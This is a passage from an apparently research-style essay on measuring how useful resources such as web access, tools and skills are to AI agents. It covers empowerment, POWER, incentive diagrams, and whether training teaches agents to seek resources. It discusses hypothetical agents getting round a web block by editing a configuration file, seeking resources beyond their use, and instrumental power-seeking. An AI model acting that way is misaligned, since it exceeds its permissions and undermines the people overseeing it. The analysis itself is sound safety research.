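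That objection is decisive when the goal is to predict what training will reinforce. If 60% of an agent's training attempts are at versions of the library bug, each of those attempts is a chance to learn to search, however similar the bugs are. The mean effect of 0.15 is then correct, and weighting families equally would understate the effect. But the 60% is misleading as a measure of breadth, because the agent could earn all the reward from those attempts with one narrow habit. A researcher should weight the mean by training attempts and separately report how many families the resource helps with.

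The number of families depends on how the researcher groups the tasks. If the library bugs are split by programming language into five families, web access helps with 5 of 13, or 38%, instead of 11%. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) replaces sharp boundaries with weights based on how similar tasks are, but the result then depends on how the researcher measures similarity. Researchers can make the grouping less arbitrary by defining families before they see any effects, using features such as the codebase or the required output, and by reporting the result for both a coarse and a fine grouping. They shouldn't group tasks by whether they need the resource, because that would put all the tasks that web access helps with in a single family.

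## Empowerment as a measure that needs no rewards

All the measures of breadth so far require a choice of tasks and weights. Empowerment seems to avoid that choice, because its formula contains no tasks or rewards. It measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew gives them one more thing they could do.

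### What an agent could do and what it does

The formula uses mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. Suppose an agent is in state s. Let A be its next action or sequence of actions, and S′ the state that follows. Then

I(A; S′ | s) = uncertainty about S′ − uncertainty about S′ once A is known,

empowerment(s) = the maximum of I(A; S′ | s) over all ways of choosing A.

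If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment, and a permission that raises the number to 16 adds 1 bit. If every action instead leads to a random state, empowerment is 0 bits, however many states there are, because the agent's choice doesn't affect where it ends up.

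*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this maximum "potential empowerment". Effective empowerment is the information in the actions an agent actually takes, so its formula does not take a maximum. A hiker on a peak with trails on every side has high potential empowerment, but has high effective empowerment only if they take different trails on different occasions.

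Giving an agent information hardly changes its potential empowerment. The coding agent could type the correct function name with or without the library's documentation, so having it hardly changes which programs the agent could produce. The documentation can change effective empowerment, because that depends on what the agent does.

However, a very competent agent can have low effective empowerment, because this measure can't exceed the unpredictability of the agent's actions (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*). Suppose a prize is always behind the second of four doors. An agent that always opens that door succeeds every time but has 0 bits of effective empowerment, while one that picks a door at random succeeds a quarter of the time and has 2 bits.

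The competent agent's actions carry information only if the prize moves between runs. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an agent pursues each goal in a fixed way, its actions carry information only about which goal it has, so N equally likely goals give at most log₂ N bits. A researcher measuring effective empowerment therefore still has to choose a set of goals for the agent.

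### Estimating empowerment from text

In a small game, a researcher can count how often each action leads to each state. Counting fails for language-model agents, because the same state can appear in many different wordings. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA for this case. It has four steps:

1. Run the agent on many different goals. From the records, draw samples that each contain an observation, the action the agent took, and a later observation from the same run. The gap between the observations is random, and short gaps are more likely than long ones.
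2. Convert each text into a short list of numbers with a language model, so that different descriptions of one state get similar numbers.
3. Train two scoring functions to pick out the true later observation from a set that also includes observations from other runs. The first function uses only the current observation, and the second also uses the action.
4. Subtract the first score from the second and average the result over all the samples.

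The difference between the scores approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the later observation's probability given the action and its probability without knowing the action. If opening the release notes makes a certain later page four times as likely, that sample contributes 2 bits. Errors in the two scores may not cancel, so an estimate can be negative even though true empowerment cannot.

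Song and colleagues checked EELMA on text versions of two games where counting is possible. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a small grid containing boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods, which allows 81 arrangements. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values.

After a model reworded the observations, counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits in Gridworld and 0.438 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 for EELMA. EELMA's Tower of Hanoi result is doubtful, though. An appendix gives its average estimate after rewording as 0.025 bits, when the true average was 0.295, and a gap that large is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127.

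### Granting reasoning and memory

Song and colleagues also changed the resources available to the agents and measured the effect on empowerment in bits. Instructing the agent to reason before each action, which gives it more compute per step, raised empowerment from 0.01 to 0.19 bits in Gridworld and from 0.09 to 0.29 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three responses raised empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Average reward generally rose along with empowerment.

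Changing the model had a similar effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher empowerment and reward than GPT-4o-mini. Empowerment rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2.

Memory made the largest difference in a login test. The researchers turned off automatic login on a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember one previous step, and on none of 20 attempts when it couldn't. Typing valid credentials averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. EELMA thus identified the step that gave the agent a useful permission, even though logging in earned no reward and the step had no label.

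### Websites and customer service

The evidence is weaker on realistic tasks. Song and colleagues used WebArena, where agents browse websites modeled on real ones, and τ-bench, where agents use tools to serve customers. The table compares empowerment's rank correlation with reward to that of the best of five simpler measures, such as the variety of states an agent visits.

| Benchmark | Data points | Empowerment | Best simpler measure |
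|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 16 (four models on four sites) | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| τ-bench | 6 (three models in two domains) | 0.71 | 0.60 |

With so few points, the 95% intervals for the correlations are roughly −0.1 to 0.75 on WebArena and −0.2 to 0.97 on τ-bench, so either could be due to chance. The models, which include GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5, are also old.

The pooled figures combine very different results. Empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of the WebArena sites (0.83 to 0.94), but the two had no clear relationship on the shopping site. GPT-4o-mini had less empowerment there than GPT-4o (0.50 bits against 0.69) but earned slightly more reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the hard part of those tasks was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

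In τ-bench's airline domain, larger models had more empowerment and more reward. In its retail domain, where no model passed more than 7% of tasks, smaller models had more empowerment. They invented many kinds of invalid tool call, and each kind produced its own error message, so their actions predicted the next observation well without helping the customer. Since the two domains show opposite trends, the pooled correlation of 0.71 must come mostly from differences between the domains, not between the models.

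Qwen2.5-32B's empowerment score was also misleadingly high on WebArena's copy of Reddit. In 41% of its runs it left the test site, usually for the real Reddit, and the variety of outside pages it reached raised the score. Web access could look broadly useful for the same reason, even if an agent used it only to browse aimlessly.

### Equal weights are still weights

Song and colleagues base their use of empowerment on a theorem from Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. In the version for language-model agents,

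√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × J,

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. J is the agent's total reward averaged over many reward functions, plus a bonus for unpredictable actions. The theorem applies to very long horizons. It assumes that the agent can reach every state, and that the probability of an action sequence rises exponentially with its expected reward. It also assumes that reward functions are uniformly distributed over all the ways of dividing a fixed total among the states.

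Under these assumptions, high empowerment guarantees a high J, but J can be high or low when empowerment is low. A resource could also raise empowerment, and with it the lower bound on J, without raising J.

The uniform distribution is a choice of weights, because it gives every state the same expected share of the reward. Suppose a coding agent can produce 1,000 versions of a program, of which one is correct. The broken versions get 99.9% of the reward on average, and a tool that lets the agent break the program in more ways counts as useful. The weights also depend on how the researcher divides up the states. If the correct program can contain any one of ten harmless comments, and each version counts as a separate state, the correct program gets about ten times the weight, just as near-copies of a task increase that task's weight in a suite.

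Ji and colleagues prove a related bound for potential empowerment. This bound also requires a reward distribution that treats all directions alike. Training mixtures are usually very uneven, and with an uneven distribution, a highly empowered state may give an agent no advantage in adapting to a new task.

### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

POWER also averages over goals, but it requires the researcher to state their distribution. In the simplest cases, POWER and empowerment rank states in the same order. An agent with n lasting options has log₂ n bits of empowerment and, with uniform random rewards, a POWER of n/(n + 1). Both increase with n, but going from 512 options to 1,024 adds one bit of empowerment and only 0.001 to POWER.

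Turner and colleagues describe two states that have equal empowerment but differ in POWER. In a simplified version with two buildings, the agent first goes left or right, then enters a red or a blue room and stays there. In the first building, left leads to red and right to blue. In the second, the agent can reach either room from either side. In both buildings, the agent can reach two places after one step and two rooms after any larger number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

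But if the rewards are on the left and in the blue room, the agent can collect both only in the second building. With uniform random rewards and a discount rate of 1/2, POWER is about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

Turner and colleagues suggest adjusting empowerment to measure information about the agent's whole path. That works here, since the first building allows two paths (1 bit) and the second allows four (2 bits). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such a version and find a larger disagreement that the adjustment doesn't remove. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and an AI assistant controls what the person's actions can affect.

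In one arrangement, the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step, but the switches have nothing to do with the goals. This allows 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits, yet the person can't reach any of the four goals, so the average success rate is 0. In the other arrangement, the switches are frozen and there are only 13 paths, or 3.7 bits, but the person can reach every goal with certainty, so the average success rate is 1.

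That example is extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random states in which every outcome was a possible goal and all goals had equal weight. These conditions favour empowerment because there are no irrelevant outcomes to inflate it. Even so, potential empowerment and average goal attainment had a rank correlation of 0.58, so they ranked about 79% of pairs of states in the same order.

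### When empowerment can replace reward

Empowerment is most useful where no grader exists. A researcher with records of a deployed agent could use it to find the moments when the agent gained access to something, as in the login test. On WebArena, training the estimator added only about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs.

Empowerment is a reasonable substitute for reward-based breadth when comparing permissions or memory within one environment, provided that most of the states an agent can reach are outcomes somebody might want, the agents succeed fairly often, and their main difficulty is getting to the right state. It is a poor substitute when the difficulty lies in reasoning, or when a resource opens up many irrelevant states. Salge and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a desired state if that state has low empowerment.

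A researcher who has even a rough training mixture should use the weighted mean effect rather than empowerment to predict what training will reinforce, because an agent gets no reward for control over things the grader doesn't check. Like any mean, average empowerment in bits also can't show how many tasks a resource helps with.

The best test of whether empowerment can substitute for reward would be to give agents several resources, one at a time, on the same realistic task suite, and check whether the resources rank in the same order by change in empowerment, measured in bits, as by change in reward. Song and colleagues compared the two changes only for reasoning and memory, in two games.

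## Obtaining a resource versus using one already provided

In Song and colleagues' login test, the agent had to find a password and type it in before it could use the site. In most experiments on the value of resources, the researcher supplies the resource at the start, so the results don't show whether an agent would gain by trying to get it, or whether training would teach the agent to try.

### What training can reinforce

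Suppose the coding agent trains on the library bug and its harness supplies web access in every attempt. The agent passes 70% of attempts with access and would pass 45% without it. Training subtracts the group average, here about 0.70, from each attempt's score and doesn't use the 45% figure. Access raises the expected score of every attempt equally, so the subtraction removes that gain.

Only the differences between attempts remain, and every attempt had access. Training can make searching more or less likely, but it can't reinforce requesting access because no attempt includes a request.

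If the agent instead starts without access and can ask a supervisor for it, training makes asking more likely when attempts with a request score higher on average than attempts without one. This only works if the agent asks at least occasionally, because an agent that never asks gets no reward for asking, however much access would help it.

A resource can therefore help on every task in a training mixture without training ever directly rewarding an attempt to obtain it. Training could directly reward attempts to obtain a much narrower resource if the agent had to obtain it each time.

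### Whether reliance could turn into seeking

This argument covers only what training reinforces directly. An agent uses the same weights in every situation, so training in one situation can change what it does in another. An agent that has learned to search whenever it is unsure might look for a way to unblock the web if the web is blocked, even if it never did so in training. The text that language models are trained on also includes many accounts of people obtaining a tool they depend on but lack.

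There is some evidence that models trained with a resource keep acting as if they have it when it is gone. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools increased tool hallucination, in which a model makes up a tool call that the available tools don't support. But acting as if a tool is available is different from trying to obtain it. Training on pure mathematics, with no tools, also increased hallucination, so reliance on tools can't be the whole explanation. Further experiments in the paper link the increase most closely to reasoning itself.

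A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same tasks, one with constant web access, one with none, and one that has to ask for it. The researcher would then give all three copies new tasks where access is missing but obtainable, and count how often each copy asks for it. If the copy that always had access asks more often than the copy that never had it, then relying on access during training has led the model to seek it when it is missing. The copy that had to ask shows how large the effect is when training directly rewards asking.

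Without such a test, the objection could be correct. Supplying a resource in every episode removes the direct reward for obtaining it, but the agent may still seek it later.

### Three arms instead of two

To measure the value of obtaining a resource, a researcher needs an arm between withholding it and granting it. In that arm the agent starts without the resource but can try to get it, at some cost. Suppose the agent's expected reward is 0.50 when web access is absent and 0.70 when it is provided, so provision adds 0.20. Half of all attempts to obtain access succeed, and trying costs 0.05 in lost time and tokens. Then

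value of trying = chance of success × value of having − cost of trying = 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.05.

| Arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Absent | 0.50 |
| Obtainable, and the agent always tries | 0.55 |
| Provided | 0.70 |

Obtaining access is worth a quarter as much as already having it. If fewer than a quarter of attempts succeeded, trying to obtain access would lower the agent's expected reward, so training would discourage it, even though providing access would still add 0.20.

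An agent that tries in only 40% of runs would score 0.52 in the obtainable arm. A small gap between the absent and obtainable arms can therefore mean that trying hardly raises the score or that the agent seldom tries. The researcher should record how often the agent tries and how often it succeeds. To measure how much asking itself lowers the score, the researcher can run a variant in which the supervisor refuses every request. An agent that always asks would then drop from 0.50 to 0.45.

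The formula also assumes that late access is as valuable as access from the start. An agent that gets access after using most of its tokens may gain much less. If late access added only 0.12, trying to get it would be worth 0.01.

A resource's breadth can also differ depending on whether the agent has to obtain it or already has it. The three invented resources A, B and C each add 0.10 on average when provided. The table applies the same terms to them as before, with the agent making a separate attempt to obtain the resource on each task. Each attempt subtracts 0.05 and succeeds half the time.

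| Resource | Effect when provided | Trying on every task | Trying only where it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, larger token budget | 0.10 on all ten tasks | 0 | 0 |
| B, obscure file tool | 1.00 on one task, 0 on nine | 0 | 0.045 |
| C, web access | 0.30 on six tasks, −0.20 on four | 0 | 0.060 |

If the agent can tell where each resource will help, the larger token budget, which helps on every task, is the least worth seeking, because its gain on any single task only just offsets the 0.05 penalty for trying. Broad usefulness is a strong reason to obtain a resource mainly when the agent can keep it. If a single success secured the larger budget for all ten tasks, trying for it would be worth 0.5 × 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.45 in total, and the agent wouldn't need to know which tasks were coming.

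### The effect of having access and the effect of using it

Agents often ignore resources they have. Suppose granting web access raises the pass rate by 6 percentage points, and the agent searches in 30% of runs. If access makes no difference in the other 70%, the whole gain comes from the runs with a search. The average effect in those runs is

6 / 0.30 = 20 points.

Howard Bloom described the same correction in 1984 for experiments in which some people offered a place on a programme never turn up.

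Uptake is the fraction of runs that use a resource. Li and colleagues counted the SkillsBench runs in which an agent opened or invoked a skill that came with the task, and found that uptake ranged from 46.4% to 99.2% across 18 configurations. The table shows the correction applied to five of these configurations. Its last column shows how much better runs that used a skill scored than runs that didn't, calculated from the published rates.

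| Configuration | Gain from supplying skills (points) | Uptake (%) | Implied effect among users (points) | Users minus non-users (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 19.7 | 99.2 | 20 | Too few non-users |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands | 19.0 | 54.0 | 35 | 35 |
| Kimi K2.6 in OpenHands | 20.6 | 57.9 | 36 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands | 7.1 | 55.9 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 4.1 | 46.4 | 9 | 18 |

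If the correction is right, comparing runs that used a skill with runs that did not greatly underestimates the benefit of using one for Kimi K2.6 and overestimates it by about a factor of two for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Kimi K2.6 passed about half of the runs in which skills were supplied but it opened none, compared with 33.4% of runs in which no skills were supplied. It may have left skills unopened mainly on easy tasks.

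The other explanation is that the skills helped without being opened. Dividing by uptake would then overstate the effect of use, because that correction assumes a resource helps only when the agent uses it. Agents find each skill through a one-line description, and a description that names the right method might be enough for a capable model. Similarly, an agent that knows it can restore deleted files might attempt a bolder repair and succeed without restoring anything.

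Granting a resource can also do harm when agents don't use it, as Paturi and colleagues found with tools that models didn't need. If the tool's description lowers the score by 4 points in every run, using the tool has to add (6 + 4) / 0.30 = 33 points to produce a net gain of 6. Another problem is that agents in the withheld arm may find the same information elsewhere. If 10% of them do, the grant raises use by only 20 percentage points, and the effect among users is 6 / 0.20 = 30 points.

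A placebo tests whether the mere presence of a resource does harm, but the estimate of that harm has to be precise when uptake is low. In the placebo comparison by Lyu and colleagues, the 95% interval for Qwen3-14B ran from −0.040 to 0.007, so neutral text could have lowered performance by as much as 4 points. At 30% uptake, a loss of that size would shift the estimated effect of use by 13 points.

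A developer deciding whether to supply a resource needs the average gain over all runs, which is 6 points. The 20-point gain in runs where the agent searched helps explain that average, because it shows that the resource is valuable when used and that low uptake limits the overall gain. It doesn't show how much the other 70% of runs would gain from searching, since the agent may have been right not to search in those runs.

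Low uptake also slows learning. If an agent uses a resource in 2% of attempts, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no use of it. The algorithm can't learn from those groups that using the resource helps.

### What incentive diagrams add

The difference between having a resource and obtaining it has a formal counterpart in causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for its utility, and others for the relevant variables. An arrow into the decision means the agent observes that variable before it decides. Any other arrow means one variable affects another.

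In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to separate several ways a variable can matter to an agent. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding, and value of control if the agent could do better by setting it. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its decision can change its utility by changing that variable.

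The forum post *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass. He would like to control the weather, so the weather has value of control. But none of his decisions affect the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive over it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for ignoring this difference. That definition counted things an agent can't feasibly bring about, so it overstated the incentives that shape the agent's behaviour.

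The coding agent is in Mr Jones's position when its harness fixes web access in advance. The new function name has value of information, and web access has value of control if the harness sometimes leaves it off, but the diagram has no arrow from the agent's decision into web access. If the agent can ask the supervisor for access, the diagram gains a path from the request through web access, the release notes and the edit to the test result. Because web access lies on that path, the agent can now have an instrumental control incentive over it.

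A variable in the diagram can have an instrumental control incentive only if it lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that this criterion is sound and complete, meaning that there is never an incentive without such a path, and that for any diagram with one, some choice of probabilities and utilities produces an incentive.

The criterion doesn't measure how strong the incentive is, and the incentive itself excludes any utility lost by acting. Under the formal definition, the incentive exists if changing access to the value it would have had after a different decision, while keeping the actual decision fixed, would change utility. If requests succeed 20% of the time, access gained by asking is worth 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive over access. But asking also reduces utility by 0.05, so an optimal agent won't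 ask. The three-arm experiment measures the net effect of asking, which the diagram can't show.

The theory is also limited to a single decision by an optimal agent, whereas obtaining and then using a resource takes at least two. An analysis could get around this by treating the request as the only decision and the agent's later editing as fixed behaviour. A developer could still use such a diagram before training to check which resources an agent's actions can affect. However, the check will miss any route the diagram omits, and the agent may later find such a route, including one that breaks the rules.

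### Whether agents ask for what helps them

Even when requests carry no penalty and always succeed, an agent may ask for the wrong resource. Lyu and colleagues tested this by showing four models a failed program and letting each choose a planning step, a specification of the required behaviour, a test report, or nothing before revising it. The researchers had already measured how much each resource helped the same model with the same program, so they could score every choice.

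Given a choice of a test report, a planning step or a specification, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected the test report in 95% to 100% of cases, both on short problems and on real projects. On the short problems, their choices gained 0.029 to 0.064 less than random choices would have. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test report alone added 0.010, the planning step 0.023 and the specification 0.089, so choosing at random would have gained 0.041 on average. The three models achieved only 10% to 27% of the gain available from the best choice for each program.

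GPT-5.6 did better on the short problems. It asked for the specification in 49% of cases and gained 0.071, compared with 0.050 for a random choice, though this difference could be due to chance. On real projects it also preferred feedback, choosing it in 71% of cases. Changing the order of the options affected the choices somewhat, but the other three models still chose feedback in most cases under every order.

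The preference for test reports may come from training. Coding agents run tests constantly during training, but they don't receive specifications written by someone who has seen the solution. Test results are also likely to be more useful over a long run than in a single revision, so a habit that helps an agent in ordinary work could have misled it here. The probe can't show where the preference came from, but it does show that a resource's measured value can be a poor predictor of which resource an agent requests.

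A related question is when to stop acquiring resources. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, studied a harness that has a ranked list of tools and must decide how many to give an agent before it starts. They define the payoff as the value of the task minus λ times the total cost of the tools, where λ sets how much cost matters. Let V be the expected value with the current tools and V′ the expected value with one more, which costs c. Adding that tool and then stopping is worthwhile if

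(V′ − V) / c ≥ λ.

With λ = 0.12 and a cost of 1, the next tool has to raise the expected value by at least 0.12. This one-step rule can stop too early when a task needs two more tools and the next one alone adds nothing. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to compare stopping now with the best result from any longer list.

They tested it with a live agent on customer-service tasks in the retail part of τ-bench, where the agent could have up to seven lookup tools.

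| Tools supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.58 |
| Those the classifier chose (4.4 on average) | 0.67 |
| Exactly those the task required | 0.67 |
| The required tools minus one | 0.24 |

The classifier withheld more than a third of the tools with no detectable loss, and its apparent advantage over full access could be due to chance. Leaving out one required tool lowered the score by 43 points. On these tasks, acquiring slightly too many tools is therefore much safer than acquiring too few, unless tools are expensive. But the classifier chose the tools, after training on past tasks labelled with the tools they required, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would choose for itself.

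### Resources that agents make for themselves

An agent can also obtain a resource by making it. SkillsBench tested this on three configurations. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The table gives pass rates as percentages.

| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Supplied skills |
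|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Skills that the agent wrote itself lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points on tasks where supplied skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The design resembles the three arms, except that the agent could not choose whether to try writing skills.

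Li and colleagues read a small number of runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, the agent wrote its skills in the same trial as the task, which could leave too little of the trial for the task itself. One agent had already exported a 3D model correctly while preparing its skill, but it saved the file in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task. The trial ended while it was still writing the skill.

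Some skills that agents did use contained errors presented as fact. One gave the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script that converted them. Both runs that used it submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although the benchmark's grader later changed to accept the millimetre reading. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact components at fault and the identifiers that the grader checked. It was close to an answer key for that one task, so it would have helped with almost no others.

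These findings don't fully explain the deficit. If agents ignored the skills, their scores should have been close to those with no skills, not 11 points lower. Missing runs could account for at most about three of those points. The runs that Li and colleagues read were also extreme cases, so 10 in 12 isn't an estimate of how often agents ignore their own skills. The experiment gives good evidence that agents gained nothing from this way of making skills, and weaker evidence that making them caused the harm.

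A tool that an agent makes for itself is most useful if the agent can reuse it. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a stream of 60 mathematics problems of eight types. A model could write at most three scripts, and each script solved every later problem of its type. Three types were common, at about 28% of the stream each, and five were rare, at 3% each. A model that writes a script for the first problem it sees may waste one of its three scripts on a rare type.

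Wang and Xu also presented the same streams as a game in which the model draws coloured balls and may keep up to three colours. They measured the percentage of a model's commitments that it made the first time a type appeared.

| Model | Coloured balls | Claiming problem types, no code | Code required but not graded | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 33 | 99 | 100 |
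| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 92 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 29 | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 0 | 39 | 100 |

Committing at once isn't an obvious mistake for a model that doesn't know how the streams were made. If all mixtures of the eight types are equally likely, waiting for a type to appear twice scores 37.0 points on average and committing at first sight scores 36.7. On the benchmark's own streams, the figures are 43.0 and 34.6. The same models wait when they collect balls but not when they write scripts, and this difference needs explaining because the information and the rewards are the same in both versions. The two GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered their performance, but it was off in both versions.

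Wang and Xu then trained a model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to play the ball game well. Its rate of committing at first sight fell from 74% to 6%, and stayed low when coins or arrows replaced the balls. But the training made no detectable difference when the items were mathematics problems, even when the model had no code to write. The training directly rewarded a policy for acquiring things, and that policy still didn't carry over to a closely related setting. So an agent that has learned only to use a resource may not easily learn to seek it as a by-product. The evidence comes from one fairly small model after 20 training steps, and larger models with more varied training may generalise further.

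Wang and Xu suggest that the models' eagerness comes from how developers train them to code. Coding datasets usually consist of unrelated problems with separate rewards, and nothing carries over between them, so a script has no value after the problem it was written for. Training therefore rewards solving the current problem, not saving a limited budget for later. This is a conjecture, but a researcher could test it by training two copies of a model on the same problems and letting only one keep its scripts between problems. Scripts would be equally useful to both copies on any single problem, but only the copy that kept them would earn reward by choosing which scripts to build for later.

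## What broad usefulness predicts about the goals agents learn

Suppose web access has the highest breadth score of any resource in a training mixture. It is tempting to infer that the trained agent will treat web access as a goal and seek it even when it has no use for it. That inference needs four premises:

1. Web access helps on many of the training tasks.
2. The agent can obtain access during training, and earns more reward when it does.
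3. Training strengthens a general tendency to get access, rather than many separate habits.
4. The tendency persists where access is no longer useful.

A breadth score shows whether access helps on many tasks, but not whether the agent could have obtained access or would have gained by trying. Adding a third arm to the experiment, in which the agent starts without access but can obtain it, can show both. Neither version of the experiment can distinguish a general tendency to seek access from a set of separate habits that earn the same reward. Persistence in seeking access is visible only on tasks where access is useless, and a breadth score records those tasks as zeros.

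### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Philosophers disagree about a similar gap in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad denies that the usefulness of something is enough to show that agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

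He adds that the argument for an AI catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, on which agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Tarsney's theorems close part of the gap because they concern what an agent would choose, but they don't settle the bank case. An agent that objects to robbery cares whether a robbery took place, and robbing the bank rules out every outcome without one. The robber therefore gains money but not power in Tarsney's simplest sense, which requires keeping all the old options.

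Reinforcement strengthens whatever behaviour scores well in training, whether or not an ideal agent with the same values would choose it. Suppose the coding agent's grader checks only the final tests. The agent then earns the same reward for passing them whether it edits a configuration file to get round a web block or its supervisor grants access. If the edit raises the agent's average score, training makes it more likely. The agent will avoid the edit only if the reward penalises it or other training has instilled strong enough scruples.

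Thorstad thinks that capable models do have such scruples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. An answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent does during a task, but his point about degree is harder to answer. Training that rewards requests for web access makes an agent more likely to request it, but such requests are very far from disempowering anyone, and a breadth score doesn't measure how far an agent would go.

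### One tendency or many habits

Evidence that training produces general tendencies is mixed. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a model can run commands. A small model's rate of using external resources rose from 0.8% to 4.1%, and its rates of managing files and running computations rose from 2.9% to just over 7%. The paper argues that these skills transfer broadly because they help in many domains, but a larger model's rates barely changed. The small model's average number of turns also fell from 23.7 to 7.0, so a higher rate of use needn't mean more uses per task.

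*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports that a task's domain heavily constrains transfer. Mathematics, code and science transfer well, but training on harder problems can make a model much worse at simpler, related ones. Wang and Xu's model learned to wait before committing in a ball-collecting game, but didn't wait when the items were mathematics problems. Most studies can't show how broadly training transfers because, as *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, they test agents mainly on tasks similar to those in training.

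In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them again with a different object. Afterwards they put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. When the two training goals shared a feature, such as shape, agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage. They valued the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

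In these mazes, training favoured what the tasks had in common over what was specific to one of them. A broadly useful resource is also common to many tasks, so a similar effect would favour a general tendency to seek it. The analogy is loose, though, because a cross looks the same in every maze, whereas the need for a web search looks different in a bug report and a legal question.

### Keys, chests and useless resources

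An agent that keeps seeking a resource that is no longer useful seems to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a simple example to show that this confusion can lead to highly undesirable outcomes in certain environments.

The classic case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained an agent on a maze game where only opening chests earned reward and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

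Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it gave more frequent feedback than opening chests while still correlating with reward. Keys were also scarce in every training maze, so the agent never had a surplus and couldn't learn to leave extra keys alone. The experiment shows that an agent can keep a tendency after it stops being useful, but not that usefulness across many kinds of tasks makes this more likely, because every maze involved the same kind of task.

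More varied training can prevent such errors. In the platform game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level learned to run to the end and ignore the coin. Agents generalised much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

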